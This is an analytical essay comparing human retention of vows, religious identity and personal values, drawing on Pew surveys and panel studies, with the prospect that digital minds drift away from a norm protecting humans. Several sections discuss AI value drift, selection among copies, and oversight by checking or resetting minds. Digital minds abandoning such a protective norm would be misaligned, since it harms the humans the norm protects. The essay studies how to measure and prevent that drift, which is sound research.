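# How Faithfully People Pass On Values, and What That Implies for Drift in Digital Minds

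## What the comparison between human and digital change is for

People often want their values to outlast them. Parents bring children up in a religion, monks teach their vows to novices, and the founders of states and charities write rules for officers not yet born. A commitment here is a value or rule that a person or group intends to keep and, often, to hand on. Drift is any change in a commitment that its original holders did not intend. Both terms also apply to digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers. Several philosophers, economists and AI researchers have asked whether such minds would keep the commitments they start with, and human experience is the first place to look for an answer.

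### A norm that protects humans

Suppose that over some decades people hand over much of the world's work to digital minds, which run the factories, write the software, staff the government offices and do most of the research. The minds soon far outnumber humans. At the start, nearly all of them respect a norm that humans keep their lives, their property and a secure share of what the economy produces, even where digital minds could use the same resources for their own ends. Will the norm still hold after years in which the minds multiply and new versions replace old ones?

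The problem behind this case comes from Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), which compares three ways of dividing the world's resources: everything to humans, everything to digital minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people can, or 99.99% to those minds and 0.01% to humans. Someone who adds up everybody's welfare would find the third division almost as good as the second. Ordinary humans might find the third division more than 90% as desirable as having everything, because digital minds could make the world many orders of magnitude richer.

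Such a bargain would be hard to keep, because digital minds would form an enormous majority, and ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to control transfer payments and property law. Shulman and Bostrom suggest one approach, which is to create a supermajority of digital minds that live well and want to preserve the arrangement, including when they design later generations. Human safety would then depend on that commitment and on each handover of it from a holder to a successor.

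The case begins with the norm already in place, so it leaves out the alignment problem of getting an AI system to want what its makers intend in the first place.

### Digital minds, copies and successors

A digital mind could be an AI system or an emulation, which is a computer model of one person's brain detailed enough to think as that person did. Whether either would be conscious is disputed, but the case does not depend on the answer. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, we can ascribe preferences to a system whenever that helps explain its goal-directed behaviour, without deciding whether it has experiences. In this sense, a digital mind holds the protective norm if it reliably acts on that norm.

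A digital mind consists of data, which a computer can copy exactly, so a copy starts out identical to the original. If the original respects a norm, the copy will at first respect it too, with the same exceptions and misunderstandings.

An operator can also run many copies, or instances, of one stored mind. Ten thousand instances might start work on the same morning, one negotiating with human landowners and another managing a mine. They begin alike but take in different information, and if they retain what they learn, their values may come to differ too. The operator can also shut an instance down and start a fresh one from the stored state, which discards whatever the old one learned. Bostrom and Shulman, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), observe that two instances could be more alike than one person is at two widely separated ages.

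An exact copy of a mind may still want something different from its original. If an emulated person wants to prosper, each copy will want to prosper itself, and these wishes can conflict. Bostrom and Shulman therefore single out "non-indexical" goals, whose content does not depend on who holds them. Copying a mind that has only such goals produces a population with identical motives. The protective norm can take this form, since "nobody may seize what belongs to humans" means the same thing in every copy.

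A trained successor is a new model rather than a copy of an older one. It acquires its values by training, for example on an older model's output, roughly as a pupil learns from a teacher, and it can get things wrong. This is closer to how children acquire values from their parents than exact copying is.

In the running case, training produces each new edition and copying multiplies it. Shulman and Bostrom expect editions to turn over quickly, because an operator who deletes one digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully capable mind of the newest edition, whereas a human replacement takes nine months to be born and must then learn everything. Economic pressure would favour frequent replacement. The size of the population is therefore a poor guide to how many risky handovers the norm has gone through. Making a million exact copies may add none, but training the next edition adds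 one that affects every mind that will run on it.

Digital minds could also think faster than people, and Shulman and Bostrom consider it likely that those with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a digital mind would go through thirty years of subjective time (time measured by how much thinking a mind does), about one human generation, in eleven days. Bostrom and Shulman also note that someone could reprogram a digital mind's goals directly, with or without its consent, which has no close human parallel.

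### Why human experience, and two uses for it

Forecasters often estimate how a new case will turn out by taking a rate from a reference class, a set of past cases. Digital minds have no long history to draw on, but humans have left records of what they promised and what they later did. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), give another reason to compare digital minds with humans, who are our only example of general intelligence. (They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.) Human values seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought spread through the mind. If the values of digital minds are similar, new experience might shift them as it shifts ours.

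Human value change as a whole would be a bad reference class, though. Tastes in clothing and opinions about taxes change without anyone trying to stop them, while the makers of the protective norm would be trying hard to preserve it. Vows, religious upbringing and founding rules are closer comparisons, because people mean those to last too.

Even this narrower class needs correcting before anyone applies it to software. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list the usual reasons people's goals change: physical condition (such as starvation), age, social pressure, and new information or arguments. A digital mind need not starve or grow old, but it may well keep learning, and other minds may well press it to conform. For such reasons, the three do not regard the instability of past governments as strong evidence that future stability is impossible.

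One use of the human record is to forecast change in digital minds from the rate at which people's deliberately kept commitments decay. Bostrom and Shulman reason in this way about political upheaval. If wars, revolutions and expropriations continue at historically typical intervals, but on digital timescales, a human being would have to survive an implausibly large number of them in a normal lifespan. In *AI is Acceleration*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that descendants have consistently changed their priorities, norms and values, even when their ancestors disapproved, and he thinks we should by default expect AIs to do the same. To prevent it, he argues, ancestors would need powers over their descendants that no earlier generation has had.

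A forecast of this sort depends heavily on whether one counts years, the amount of thinking, or the number of times a model is replaced. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a community has a 1% chance of losing a protective norm in any given year. After about seventy years, the chance that the norm survives has fallen to one half. If digital minds think a thousand times faster than people and the danger grows with the amount of thinking, the seventy years shrink to less than four weeks. If the danger comes only when a new model replaces an old one, neither figure is right, and the forecast depends on how often developers train successors. Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), doubts that clock time matters much compared with the rate of events that the creatures concerned experience. Clock time plainly does matter for the humans in the running case, who live by the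 calendar and would have only a month to respond to a norm that lapses in a month.

People can also use the human record to decide how much change to accept in digital minds. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson proposes that people should accept changes in digital minds' cultures and values that are roughly similar, in style and degree, to those biological humans would have gone through had there been no digital minds, even if the changes happen sooner in digital minds.

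A budget is appealing partly because digital minds have no obvious starting point. Shulman and Bostrom remark that human cultures routinely pass on norms through education, dialogue and admonishment, and that proposing to fix a child's dispositions by genetic engineering would be more controversial. Parents who decline to engineer a child can leave its dispositions to nature, but programmers may have no such default and may have to choose a set of preferences. The change that humans would have undergone anyway could serve as the default, although whether it is the right one for a norm that keeps people alive is open to dispute.

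The same number can be used to forecast how much digital minds will drift or to set how much drift is allowed. If digital minds turn out to keep their commitments ten times longer than people do, the forecast is wrong, but the allowance still stands, because allowing drift doesn't require that it happen. And even a correct forecast that a norm will decay does not make the decay acceptable, least of all to the people the norm protects.

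### Two expectations

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values without loss and to build institutions that pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Writing records only a little of what its writers thought, and nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. A computer could store an entire mind, protect the data with error correction, keep copies in many places, and restart the mind whenever a hard case needed judging. The three claim only that this is possible and do not estimate how likely anyone is to do it. They argue that an institution could last that long if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the power to defend itself, and they think it plausible that less effort would be enough. They call the parts of the argument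 about storing information and resisting outside disruption solid. They are less certain of the part about motives, because a mind that acts in the world has to keep learning, and they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. But they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate whatever internal drift it wanted to. In the running case, the protective norm could last as long as it matters if somebody builds the safeguards and continues to want them.

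Hanson, by contrast, expects digital minds to drift much as people do. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he argues that digital minds made in our image would take their key norms and values from their culture. If they inherit roughly our mixture of reluctance to change things and admiration for those who change them, he sees no reason to expect their natural rate of internal drift to differ much from ours. The pace would be far quicker, though, in step with an economy that might double every few months, and he also expects competition among digital minds to intensify. On this view, the protective norm would drift as other inherited norms do, but sooner. Because he argues by analogy with people, his conclusion would not cover a digital mind designed without our admiration for cultural rebels.

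These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what a determined institution could do to minds that it checks and resets, while Hanson describes minds with room to make a culture of their own. He thinks humans may, out of fear, impose strong controls for a while, but he likens this to slavery and counts it as a drawback. So the future of the norm depends partly on whether experience alters digital minds' values as it alters ours, and partly on whether anyone keeps checking and resetting those minds.

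### The order of the comparison

Setting the human record against these expectations takes six steps.

1. Choose a measure. This means deciding what counts as still holding the same commitment, and then putting vows, upbringing and founding rules on a common scale, such as the chance of loss per year.
2. Collect human rates, for commitments that one person keeps through life, for those that pass from parents to children, and for those that institutions carry.
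3. Find out what makes some traditions hold much better than others, since the makers of digital minds could borrow the method.
4. Remove the causes of loss that exact copying removes. Trained successors need separate treatment here, because they have to learn their values.
5. Add the causes that copying strengthens. One of these is selection, the change in a population that occurs because holders of some values multiply faster than holders of others.
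6. Compare the corrected rate with the human one, first as a forecast of what will happen to the norm and then as a possible allowance for how much change to accept.

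## Deciding what counts as the same commitment and how to measure its loss

Anyone estimating how fast people lose a commitment first has to decide what counts as losing it. The thing kept could be a name, a belief, a practice, a form of words or the meaning of those words. Its holder could be a person, a family line or an institution. American Catholicism is a good example of how much these decisions matter, because pollsters have asked Catholics about both their identity and their practice.

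### Keeping the name and dropping the practice

A woman who grew up Catholic may tell an interviewer that she is Catholic, though she last went to Mass for a cousin's wedding. Like her, 40% of American Catholics seldom or never attend Mass, according to Pew Research Center's *47% of U.S. Adults Have a Personal or Family Connection to Catholicism* (2025). Whether she has kept her commitment depends on whether the test is identity or attendance, and so does the share of people raised Catholic who have kept theirs.

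| What has to survive | Share of Americans raised Catholic who still have it |
|---|---|
| Calling oneself Catholic in any sense, including by culture or ancestry | about 70% |
| Giving Catholicism as one's religion | 57% |
| Giving it as one's religion and attending Mass weekly | about 16% |
| The same, plus daily prayer and yearly confession | about 7% |

The 57% comes from Pew Research Center's *Religious switching*, which uses a 2023-24 survey of 36,908 adults. The other figures combine several of Pew's results. *Catholic connections* (Tevington and Smith, 2025) reports that 9% of adults are "cultural Catholics", who call themselves Catholic only "aside from religion", and that 44% of this group grew up Catholic. Adding those raised Catholic to the 57% gives about 70%. Pew also found that 28% of people who grew up Catholic and still identify as Catholic go to Mass at least weekly, and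 that 13% of all Catholics do all three things in the last row.

A retention rate is the share of holders, or of their successors, who still hold a commitment after a stated time or handover, so it has to start with people who held that commitment. The lower rows of the table don't start there, so they are not yet retention rates. Some people who grew up Catholic had parents who rarely went to church, so they had no weekly practice to lose. A fair test of the practice would start with children who attended every week.

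Measuring belief would give yet another answer. Only 46% of American Catholics call receiving the Eucharist, the central rite of the Mass, an essential part of being Catholic. 14% of people who grew up Catholic now call themselves Protestant, though many presumably still believe much of what they learned about Christ. Communities also sometimes preserve a text exactly while its readers come to understand it differently.

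How broadly a category is defined matters as much as what kind of category it is. Seven in ten Americans who grew up Protestant are still Protestant, but only 44% remain in the same denominational family, such as Baptist or Lutheran. Pew's 2023-24 survey found that 76% of people raised Jewish still gave Judaism as their religion. The Forward's *Nearly a quarter of Americans raised Jewish have left the religion* compares this with a 2020 survey, in which the figure was 88% because it also counted people who saw themselves as Jewish without being religious.

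Behaviour is the test for the protective norm, but it is evidence only when a mind has a chance to break the norm. If a mind has never been able to take human property, the fact that it leaves such property alone is weak evidence that it holds the norm. An estimator would therefore also need test cases in which the mind would benefit from breaking the norm.

### Whose commitment it is

Pew's 57% is the share of people raised Catholic who were still Catholic when surveyed. It leaves out children of Catholic parents who were not raised in the faith. The full rate of transmission from parents to children is the share of Catholic parents' children who are raised Catholic, multiplied by the share of those children who stay Catholic. If 90% were raised Catholic (an invented figure) and 57% of those stayed, the full rate would be about 51%.

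For the Church as an institution, the answer could be different. Pew counts 8.4 people who have left Catholicism for every person who has joined it, but departures alone do not change the Church's doctrine. An institution can also rewrite a rule without losing members. In the running case, the three kinds of holder correspond to a single running instance, a line of successive editions, and the organisation that trains and runs them. A lab might keep publishing the protective norm unchanged while its newest models did not follow it.

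### What common measures leave out

A retention rate leaves out people who take up a commitment from outside. It also counts lukewarm and devoted holders the same, and it misses people who lapse and return between surveys.

Researchers who study families often report a parent-child correlation, which measures how closely children's positions follow their parents' relative to other families. It equals the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and runs from -1 to 1. If every child went to church one step less often than its parents, the correlation would be 1 while attendance fell steadily. Storm and Voas (2012), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Religious Service Attendance*, found something close to this in surveys from 40 countries. Younger people attended less than older people at every level of parental attendance, but the slope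 linking child to parent was about the same for both. A correlation also doesn't show who influenced whom. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* cites studies in which adolescents changed their parents' attitudes towards immigrants. This makes the generations more alike even though the parents passed nothing on.

A group's average can stay the same while its members change. Suppose 90 of 100 minds hold a norm, and during a year ten of them lose it while the other ten adopt it. The share of holders is still 90%, but only 80 of the original 90 kept the norm, a retention rate of 89%. When Pew asked Americans how religious they had become over their lives, 28% said more and 29% said less. Those shares nearly cancel out, but only 21% reported no change.

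Rank-order stability measures whether people keep their places relative to one another, usually as a correlation between their ranks at two dates. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years. The average importance they gave to conformity did not change significantly in any generation, yet the rank correlation for conformity between the first and last surveys was only 0.43. Averages can also change while people largely keep their ranks. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed people in their twenties three times, four years apart. The average importance of several values changed, including rises for tradition and security and a fall for achievement, while rank correlations averaged 0.69 over the first interval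 and 0.77 over the second.

*Stick to your role!* applies rank-order stability to AI by comparing the values that language models express in different contexts instead of at different dates. But neither rank order nor parent-child correlation is much use for a population of exact copies, because both require holders who differ from one another. If a million minds all hold the protective norm equally firmly, there are no ranks to preserve. Researchers would have to measure the share of copies that still pass the same tests.

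### From a retention rate to a yearly loss rate

Human studies cover anything from a year to several generations, so their results need a common scale. If a share r of holders keeps a commitment at each handover, and each handover is independent of the last, the share left after n handovers is

r^n.

If r is instead the share left after t years, the yearly loss rate and the half-life are

yearly loss rate = -ln(r) / t

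half-life = ln(2) / yearly loss rate.

Suppose 90% of holders pass on a commitment in each 30-year generation. The loss rate is -ln(0.9)/30, or about 0.35% a year, and the half-life is about 197 years. After 300 years, which is ten handovers, 0.9^10, or about 35%, remains. The chance of loss in the next year is 1 - e^(-rate), which is almost equal to the rate when the rate is this small but noticeably lower when the rate is high.

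Assuming one 30-year handover, the formulas applied to the Catholic figures give a half-life of about 37 years for the religious label and about 58 years for the looser one, so changing the question lengthens the half-life by more than half.

Few real commitments decay at a constant rate. Pew Research Center's *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (2025) found that most Americans who leave their childhood religion do so by age 30, so a yearly rate averaged over a lifetime is too low for a 20-year-old and too high for a 60-year-old. Loss rates also differ between families. If half of all families always pass a commitment on and the other half succeed 80% of the time, the first handover keeps 90%, as in the worked example. But after ten handovers 55% of the lines still hold the commitment, rather than the 35% a constant 90% rate would give, because the families prone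 to losing it have mostly done so already. Projecting an early loss rate forward can therefore make a tradition look more fragile than it is.

### Recruits from outside

A commitment can also spread to people whose parents did not hold it. Let p be the share of holders in one generation, a the share of holders' children who hold the commitment, and b the share of other people's children who come to hold it. The share in the next generation is

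p' = a p + b(1 - p).

Setting p' equal to p gives the level at which losses and recruits balance:

resting level = b / (1 - a + b).

Each handover multiplies the distance from the resting level by a - b. Without recruits, b is zero, so the resting level is also zero and the formula reduces to an r^n decline.

Pew's figures give values for a and b if everyone who grew up in a religion counts as a holder's child. For Catholics, a is 0.57. Of all adults, 70% did not grow up Catholic and about 1.5% are Catholics who grew up as something else, so b is about 0.02. The resting level is roughly 5% of the population, compared with the 19% who are Catholic now. For Protestants, a is 0.70 and b is about 0.14, which gives a resting level of about 32%. Protestants have only moderately better retention than Catholics, but outsiders join them far more often. The calculation assumes constant rates, equal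 family sizes and no migration, so these levels are not predictions. Immigration, for example, has supported Catholic numbers.

For digital minds, b would be the chance that a new edition acquires the protective norm when its predecessor lacked it, perhaps from human writing in its training data. Even a small b would stop the norm from dying out, but a resting level of 5% would not reassure the humans the norm is meant to protect.

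### Agreement by chance

When nearly everyone holds a value, most parents and children agree about it whether or not the parents taught it. If a share p of people hold the value, two people picked at random agree with probability

p² + (1 - p)².

With p at 95%, this comes to 90.5%. A study that found parents and children agreeing 90% of the time would therefore have found no sign of transmission within families. The usual correction takes the observed agreement o and the chance agreement e and calculates

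fidelity = (o - e) / (1 - e).

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If 95% of parent-child pairs agree, fidelity is (0.95 - 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.47. When the same share of both generations holds the value, fidelity equals a - b, the child's chance of holding the value if the parent holds it minus the chance if the parent doesn't. These estimates are unreliable when a value is nearly universal, because they depend on the few families that lack it. In this example, a sample of 1,000 pairs would include only about 50 parents who lack the value.

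Unrelated people can also supply the baseline directly. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes a study that compared each child's values with the combined scores of a father, a mother and another child from different families. These strangers had as large an effect as the child's own mother and a larger one than the father. Values that people share can also make one person look more stable over time. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, tracked 465 high-school students over three years and found an average correlation of 0.66 between each student's earlier and later ordering of values. The "distinctive" correlation, which sets aside the ordering that students have in common, was 0.45.

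Fidelity and safety are separate questions. If 95% of new digital minds respect human property because they learn to from everything around them, their fidelity to their predecessors may be zero even though humans are well protected. Low fidelity is still a warning, because the norm then depends on their surroundings staying the same.

### Why measurement error looks like drift

Survey errors can look like lost commitments, because people misread questions, answer carelessly or have an off day. If everyone in a population holds a commitment permanently but 5% of answers are wrong at random, a second survey a year after the first will record 5% of the original holders as lapsed. The formulas then give a loss rate of about 5% a year and a half-life of 13.5 years, although nobody has lost the commitment. If the second survey comes ten years later, it will still record 5% as lapsed, and the calculated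 half-life will be 135 years. Real loss at a constant rate would give the same half-life over both intervals, so comparing intervals helps to expose the error.

The Dutch panel shows this pattern. Averaged over nine values, the rank correlation was 0.53 after one year and still 0.44 after twelve. Had the first year's fall been real change that continued at the same pace, almost no correlation would have remained. If instead each survey contains a constant amount of noise and people's actual values shift steadily, the two figures imply a true correlation of about 0.98 from one year to the next and about 0.8 over twelve years. These estimates may overstate stability in the Dutch population, because Leijen and colleagues kept only people who answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of the original sample.

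With three surveys, researchers can separate the two processes more formally. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how a person answers at time t:

- active updating: y(t) = y(t-1) + v(t)
- settled dispositions: y(t) = U + v(t)

Here U is a person's fixed tendency and v(t) is whatever disturbs the answer that day. Under active updating, a disturbance carries over into later answers, so answers given close together resemble each other more than answers given far apart. Under settled dispositions, the disturbance does not carry over, and the third answer resembles the first as much as it resembles the second. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, fitted a refined version of this model to 536 sets of American survey answers, each covering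 about four years. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of cases and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Religious behaviour, such as going to church, was among the exceptions, and half of those cases showed signs of lasting change.

These results are a reason to discount change between two surveys, but they do not show that adults hardly change. The method detects whether anyone changes durably but does not measure how many people do, a weakness that *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* tries to fix with a new measure. Four years is also a short period, and *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to longer panels in which people's attitudes and values changed after major life transitions.

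### Drift, new facts and changes of mind

A lasting change is not necessarily drift. Kiley and Vaisey use "updating" for a move to a new baseline "for whatever reason", so their test cannot distinguish someone who yielded to social pressure from someone who thought hard and changed her mind. Whether a lasting change is drift depends on what the original holders intended, which anyone estimating drift has to judge.

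Suppose digital minds are committed to paying humans a secure share of the economy's output. They pay at first in food and electricity, and later in access to computing power, because that has become the most valuable good. If the people who set up the norm would accept this as the secure share they had in mind, the minds are keeping the same commitment under new circumstances. But if the minds come to think that a bare subsistence ration counts as a secure share, the meaning has drifted, even if the wording is the same.

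A considered change of mind is harder to classify, especially across a handover. When Pew asked Americans who had left Catholicism for their main reason, 18% said that their beliefs had changed or that they disagreed with the Church, while 10% said they had never been very committed or had grown away from it. A daughter who rejects a doctrine after years of study may see her departure as an improvement, but to the parents who raised her in the faith it is still a loss. Whether an estimator should count such a change as drift depends on whether the original holders left room for revision. Founders who write an amendment procedure into a constitution intend to allow some changes without knowing which, so a properly adopted amendment is not drift. If they meant a clause to be permanent, even a well-argued repeal is drift from their point of view.

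An examiner can separate a change of values from a change in beliefs about the world by describing the same case in full to the old and new holders of a commitment. If their disagreement ends once each knows what the other knows, it came from a difference in information. If it persists, their values probably differ.

When people pass on a commitment, the original holder has often died or changed too, but an examiner could question a stored copy of an original digital mind. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes restarting several copies, informing them in different ways, letting some advise on how to inform the others, and then having them all discuss the change. Informing them differently matters because the order or framing of the facts could determine their conclusion. Strong disagreement between the restarted copies and the mind now in use would be a warning sign. Agreement would be good evidence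 that the original holders could have accepted the change, though an argument that misled the current mind might also mislead the copies.

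## How long people keep their values and vows within one lifetime

People never promise to hold most of their values. A woman who has cared about adventure for fifty years breaks no promise if she stops. These values give a baseline for vows and pledges, because if vowing makes a difference, people should keep their vows more reliably than they keep values they never swore to.

### Values nobody swore to

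Most long-term studies of values use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which he sorts into four groups. Conservation (security, conformity and tradition) conflicts with openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism). Self-enhancement (power and achievement) conflicts with self-transcendence, which combines benevolence towards people close to us with universalism, a concern for everyone and for nature. Respondents rate how important each value is to them, and researchers track whether these priorities last.

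Young people's priorities change the most. In the Dutch panel described earlier, Leijen and colleagues found an average rank correlation over twelve years of 0.34 among Millennials, the youngest generation, and 0.47 among baby boomers. Vecchione and colleagues followed 270 people in their twenties and found that their priorities were already becoming more stable. For three quarters of them, the correlation between each person's earlier and later rankings of the ten values was above 0.45 over the first four years and above 0.61 over the next four.

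Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two even longer German panels. One is a representative sample of 19,566 people with 26 years of data on values, and the other follows 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to 46. All the values changed up to about age 40. Among the activists, correlations between surveys three and a half years apart ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. Self-transcendence, the group of values closest to their activism, was their highest priority at 28 and had become slightly more important to them by 46. Conservation, which includes social order, politeness and tradition, gained more.

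Older adults' values keep changing, but more slowly. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) studied 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 from the same Dutch panel, including many who had missed surveys, and again found more change at younger ages. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. Their value priorities were highly stable, though women's conservation values were most stable at about 50 and less so afterwards. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a review of 25 adult samples, reports moderate to high rank-order stability even through potentially life-changing transitions.

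A rank correlation is not a retention rate, but it implies one if scores follow a bell curve at both dates. Of the people who rank in the top half for a value, the share who still do so later is

share still in the top half = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation and chance alone would give one half. The raw Dutch correlation of 0.44 gives 64% after twelve years. The earlier estimate of 0.8, which allows for survey noise, gives about 80%, or a yearly loss rate of 1.9%. Like any measure based on ranks, it misses shifts that everyone makes together.

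People probably make vows about things that matter a good deal to them, and they hold the values they find important more firmly. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, compared the answers that 2,875 Australians gave two years apart. The average correlation across twenty narrowly defined values was 0.55. They also estimated the correlation separately at different levels of importance, and at the 80th percentile of importance it averaged 0.77. For tradition, it was 0.37 at the 20th percentile and 0.90 at the 80th. They suggest that acting on a value strengthens it.

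Benevolence and security were exceptions to this pattern. They were the most important values in the sample, but they were no steadier among the people who prized them most. Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms lead people to act on these values whatever their personal priorities. The norm that protects humans may resemble benevolence, because nearly every digital mind would hold it at the start and some might hold it only because the others did.

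### Religious belief and practice in adults

*Individual-level changes in religious/spiritual beliefs and behaviors over three decades* (2023) followed parents in the Bristol area of England from pregnancy in the early 1990s until 28 years after the birth. Of mothers who said during pregnancy that they believed in God or a divine power, 80% said so again five years after the birth. Just under 20% had changed their answer to "not sure", and 2% to "no". That is a loss of about 4.5% a year if "not sure" counts as a loss, and about 0.4% if only "no" does.

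Belief changed little between the fifth and ninth years but fell clearly by the twenty-eighth. This was surprising because earlier British research had found adult religiosity fairly stable, with decline coming mainly from less religious new generations. The parents may have stopped going to church once their children left home, adopted their children's views, or felt freer to say that they had no religion. Catholic identity held steady while other Christian identities declined. Catholicism's demanding practices may strengthen attachment to it, but many of those practices have declined, and belonging to a minority could also explain the loyalty.

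Regular churchgoers often lapse. *Religious involvement over the life course* (Voas) uses a study that follows Britons born in 1970. Among those who at 34 said they practised a religion and attended services at least monthly, 54% still attended monthly at 42. That is a loss rate of 7.7% a year, but some of these people may have gone to church to get a child into a religious school, and others move in and out of churchgoing. Some of the apparent loss is also reporting error. When asked at 34 and again at 42 whether they had been raised in a religion, about a quarter of people in the study changed their answer.

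### Vows and pledges

Men and women in Catholic religious orders promise poverty, chastity and obedience, at first for a limited time and then for life. In 2013 José Rodríguez Carballo, then the second-ranking official in the Vatican department that oversees the orders, reported that about 13,100 members had left between 2008 and 2012. He put this at roughly 0.25% of members a year. He thought that cases handled elsewhere in the Vatican would bring the yearly number above 3,000, which would be about 0.3%.

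That figure mostly describes people who had taken final vows, because someone who leaves when temporary vows expire needs no permission from Rome. It also averages over many elderly members, who are unlikely to leave. Departures are uneven over time, and many priests, monks and nuns left after the Second Vatican Council of 1962 to 1965, which reformed Catholic life. The sociologists Rodney Stark and Roger Finke argue in *Catholic Religious Vocations* (2000) that the Council had taken away the special holiness that once made up for the sacrifices of religious life, while most of the sacrifices remained. A low rate measured in years with few departures is therefore a poor guide to how many members would leave together if the reasons for staying weakened for all of them.

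Marriage vows fail more often. *First Marriages in the United States* (Copen et al., 2012) used a national survey from 2006 to 2010 to estimate that 68% of American women's first marriages last at least ten years and 52% at least twenty. The loss rate is 3.9% a year in the first decade and 2.7% in the second. About 1.5% of all married American women divorce in a year, which is a fairer comparison with the Catholic figure because both cover people at every stage. Divorce is a rough measure of broken vows, though, because either spouse can end a marriage. If spouses make that choice independently, the rate per spouse is about half the rate per marriage.

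Pledges to give money are easier to break unnoticed. Giving What We Can, a charity, asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income for life to highly effective charities, and it publishes figures on the donations they record. Of 94 people who pledged in 2011 and whose pledges remain active, 60 recorded a donation in their second year, 31 in their sixth and 28 in their thirteenth, though the 28 may include some who recorded none in the sixth. The number fell by about 16.5% a year between the second and sixth years, and by only 1.5% a year between the sixth and thirteenth.

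The records can overstate or understate lapses. Someone who gives without recording it counts as lapsed, while anyone who records a gift counts as keeping the pledge, even if the gift is far below 10% of income. Even so, lapses in the records far outnumber formal withdrawals. Only 103 of roughly 9,000 lifetime pledges formally ended in 2023 and 2024, or about 0.6% a year.

| Commitment | Test of keeping it | Yearly loss rate |
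|---|---|---|
| A basic value, Dutch adults | Still in the top half, allowing for survey noise | 1.9% |
| Belief in God, Bristol mothers | Still answering "yes" after 5 years | 4.5% |
| Churchgoing, practising Britons | Still attending monthly after 8 years | 7.7% |
| First marriage, American women | Neither separated nor divorced | 3.9%, later 2.7% |
| Giving pledge, 2011 pledgers | Any donation recorded | 16.5%, later 1.5% |
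| Giving pledge, all pledgers | No formal withdrawal | 0.6% |
| Catholic religious life | No official departure | 0.25% to 0.3% |

The lowest rates in the table come from counting formal exits. A nun who has lost her faith but stays in the convent counts as keeping her vows, as does a pledger who stopped giving years ago and never told the charity. Counting only the digital minds that openly renounce the protective norm would probably also understate how many have lost it.

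### Trial periods, graded vows and dispensation

The Catholic Church requires people who join religious orders to wait several years before taking vows for life. Under its 1983 code of law, a newcomer spends at least a year as a novice and may leave freely during that time. Novices who stay then take temporary vows, usually for three to six years, and may take perpetual vows after that if they are at least 21. Someone who leaves when temporary vows expire breaks no promise. Someone who wants to leave after taking perpetual vows must ask for a dispensation from them. The law allows such requests only for the gravest reasons, and in the larger orders they go to Rome. A superior can also let a member live outside the community for up to three years before the member decides whether to leave.

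Stages like these can lower the later loss rate even if the final vow has no effect on anyone. Suppose half of all novices are steady, with a 1% yearly chance of leaving, and half are restless, with a 20% chance. At first the group loses 10.5% of its members a year. After nine years, about 91% of the steady novices remain but only 13% of the restless ones, so steady people make up 87% of the group and its yearly loss rate has fallen to about 3.4%. An observer who compared members before and after their final vows might credit the vow with a drop that happened because restless people had left.

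Giving What We Can offers a trial pledge, which lasts for a limited time and usually covers a smaller share of income. People took 4,892 of these between 2014 and 2023, and 490 people, about one for every ten trials, later made the lifetime pledge. According to Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, those who did a trial first stay with the pledge at much higher rates than the average lifetime pledger. The trial may have built a habit of giving, or it may have turned away people who would have lapsed. The second explanation seems likely to matter because people make the lifetime pledge at about 29 on average, and the panel studies found that values are still changing noticeably at that age.

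Dispensation adds a check on leaving, because people cannot void their own vows and someone else has to hear their reasons and release them. Theravada Buddhist monks can leave far more easily, by telling someone who understands them that they are giving up the training, and many Thai men ordain for only a few weeks or months. A tradition that makes leaving easy loses more members, but those who remain are more likely to want to stay.

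### Selection, the cost of leaving and the vow itself

Let V be the retention rate of people who took a vow, N that of people who did not, and C the rate the vow-takers would have had without vowing. Then

V - N = (V - C) + (C - N).

The last term, C - N, is the selection effect, since people who vow are often more committed to begin with. V - C is what the vow adds, including the consequences of breaking it and any force the promise has of its own. Nobody observes C directly, so comparing people who vowed with people who did not cannot separate the two terms.

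Matthew Bramlett and William Mosher (2002), in *Cohabitation, Marriage, Divorce, and Remarriage in the United States*, estimated that 20% of first marriages break up within five years, compared with 49% of premarital cohabitations. These figures imply yearly breakup rates of about 4.5% and 13.5%. But couples who are sure of each other are more likely to marry, so an unknown part of the gap would exist even if they didn't marry. Something similar happens when people choose a career. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study in which English police trainees were surveyed before training and again nine months later. The results suggested that people who already prize a value are the most likely to develop it further.

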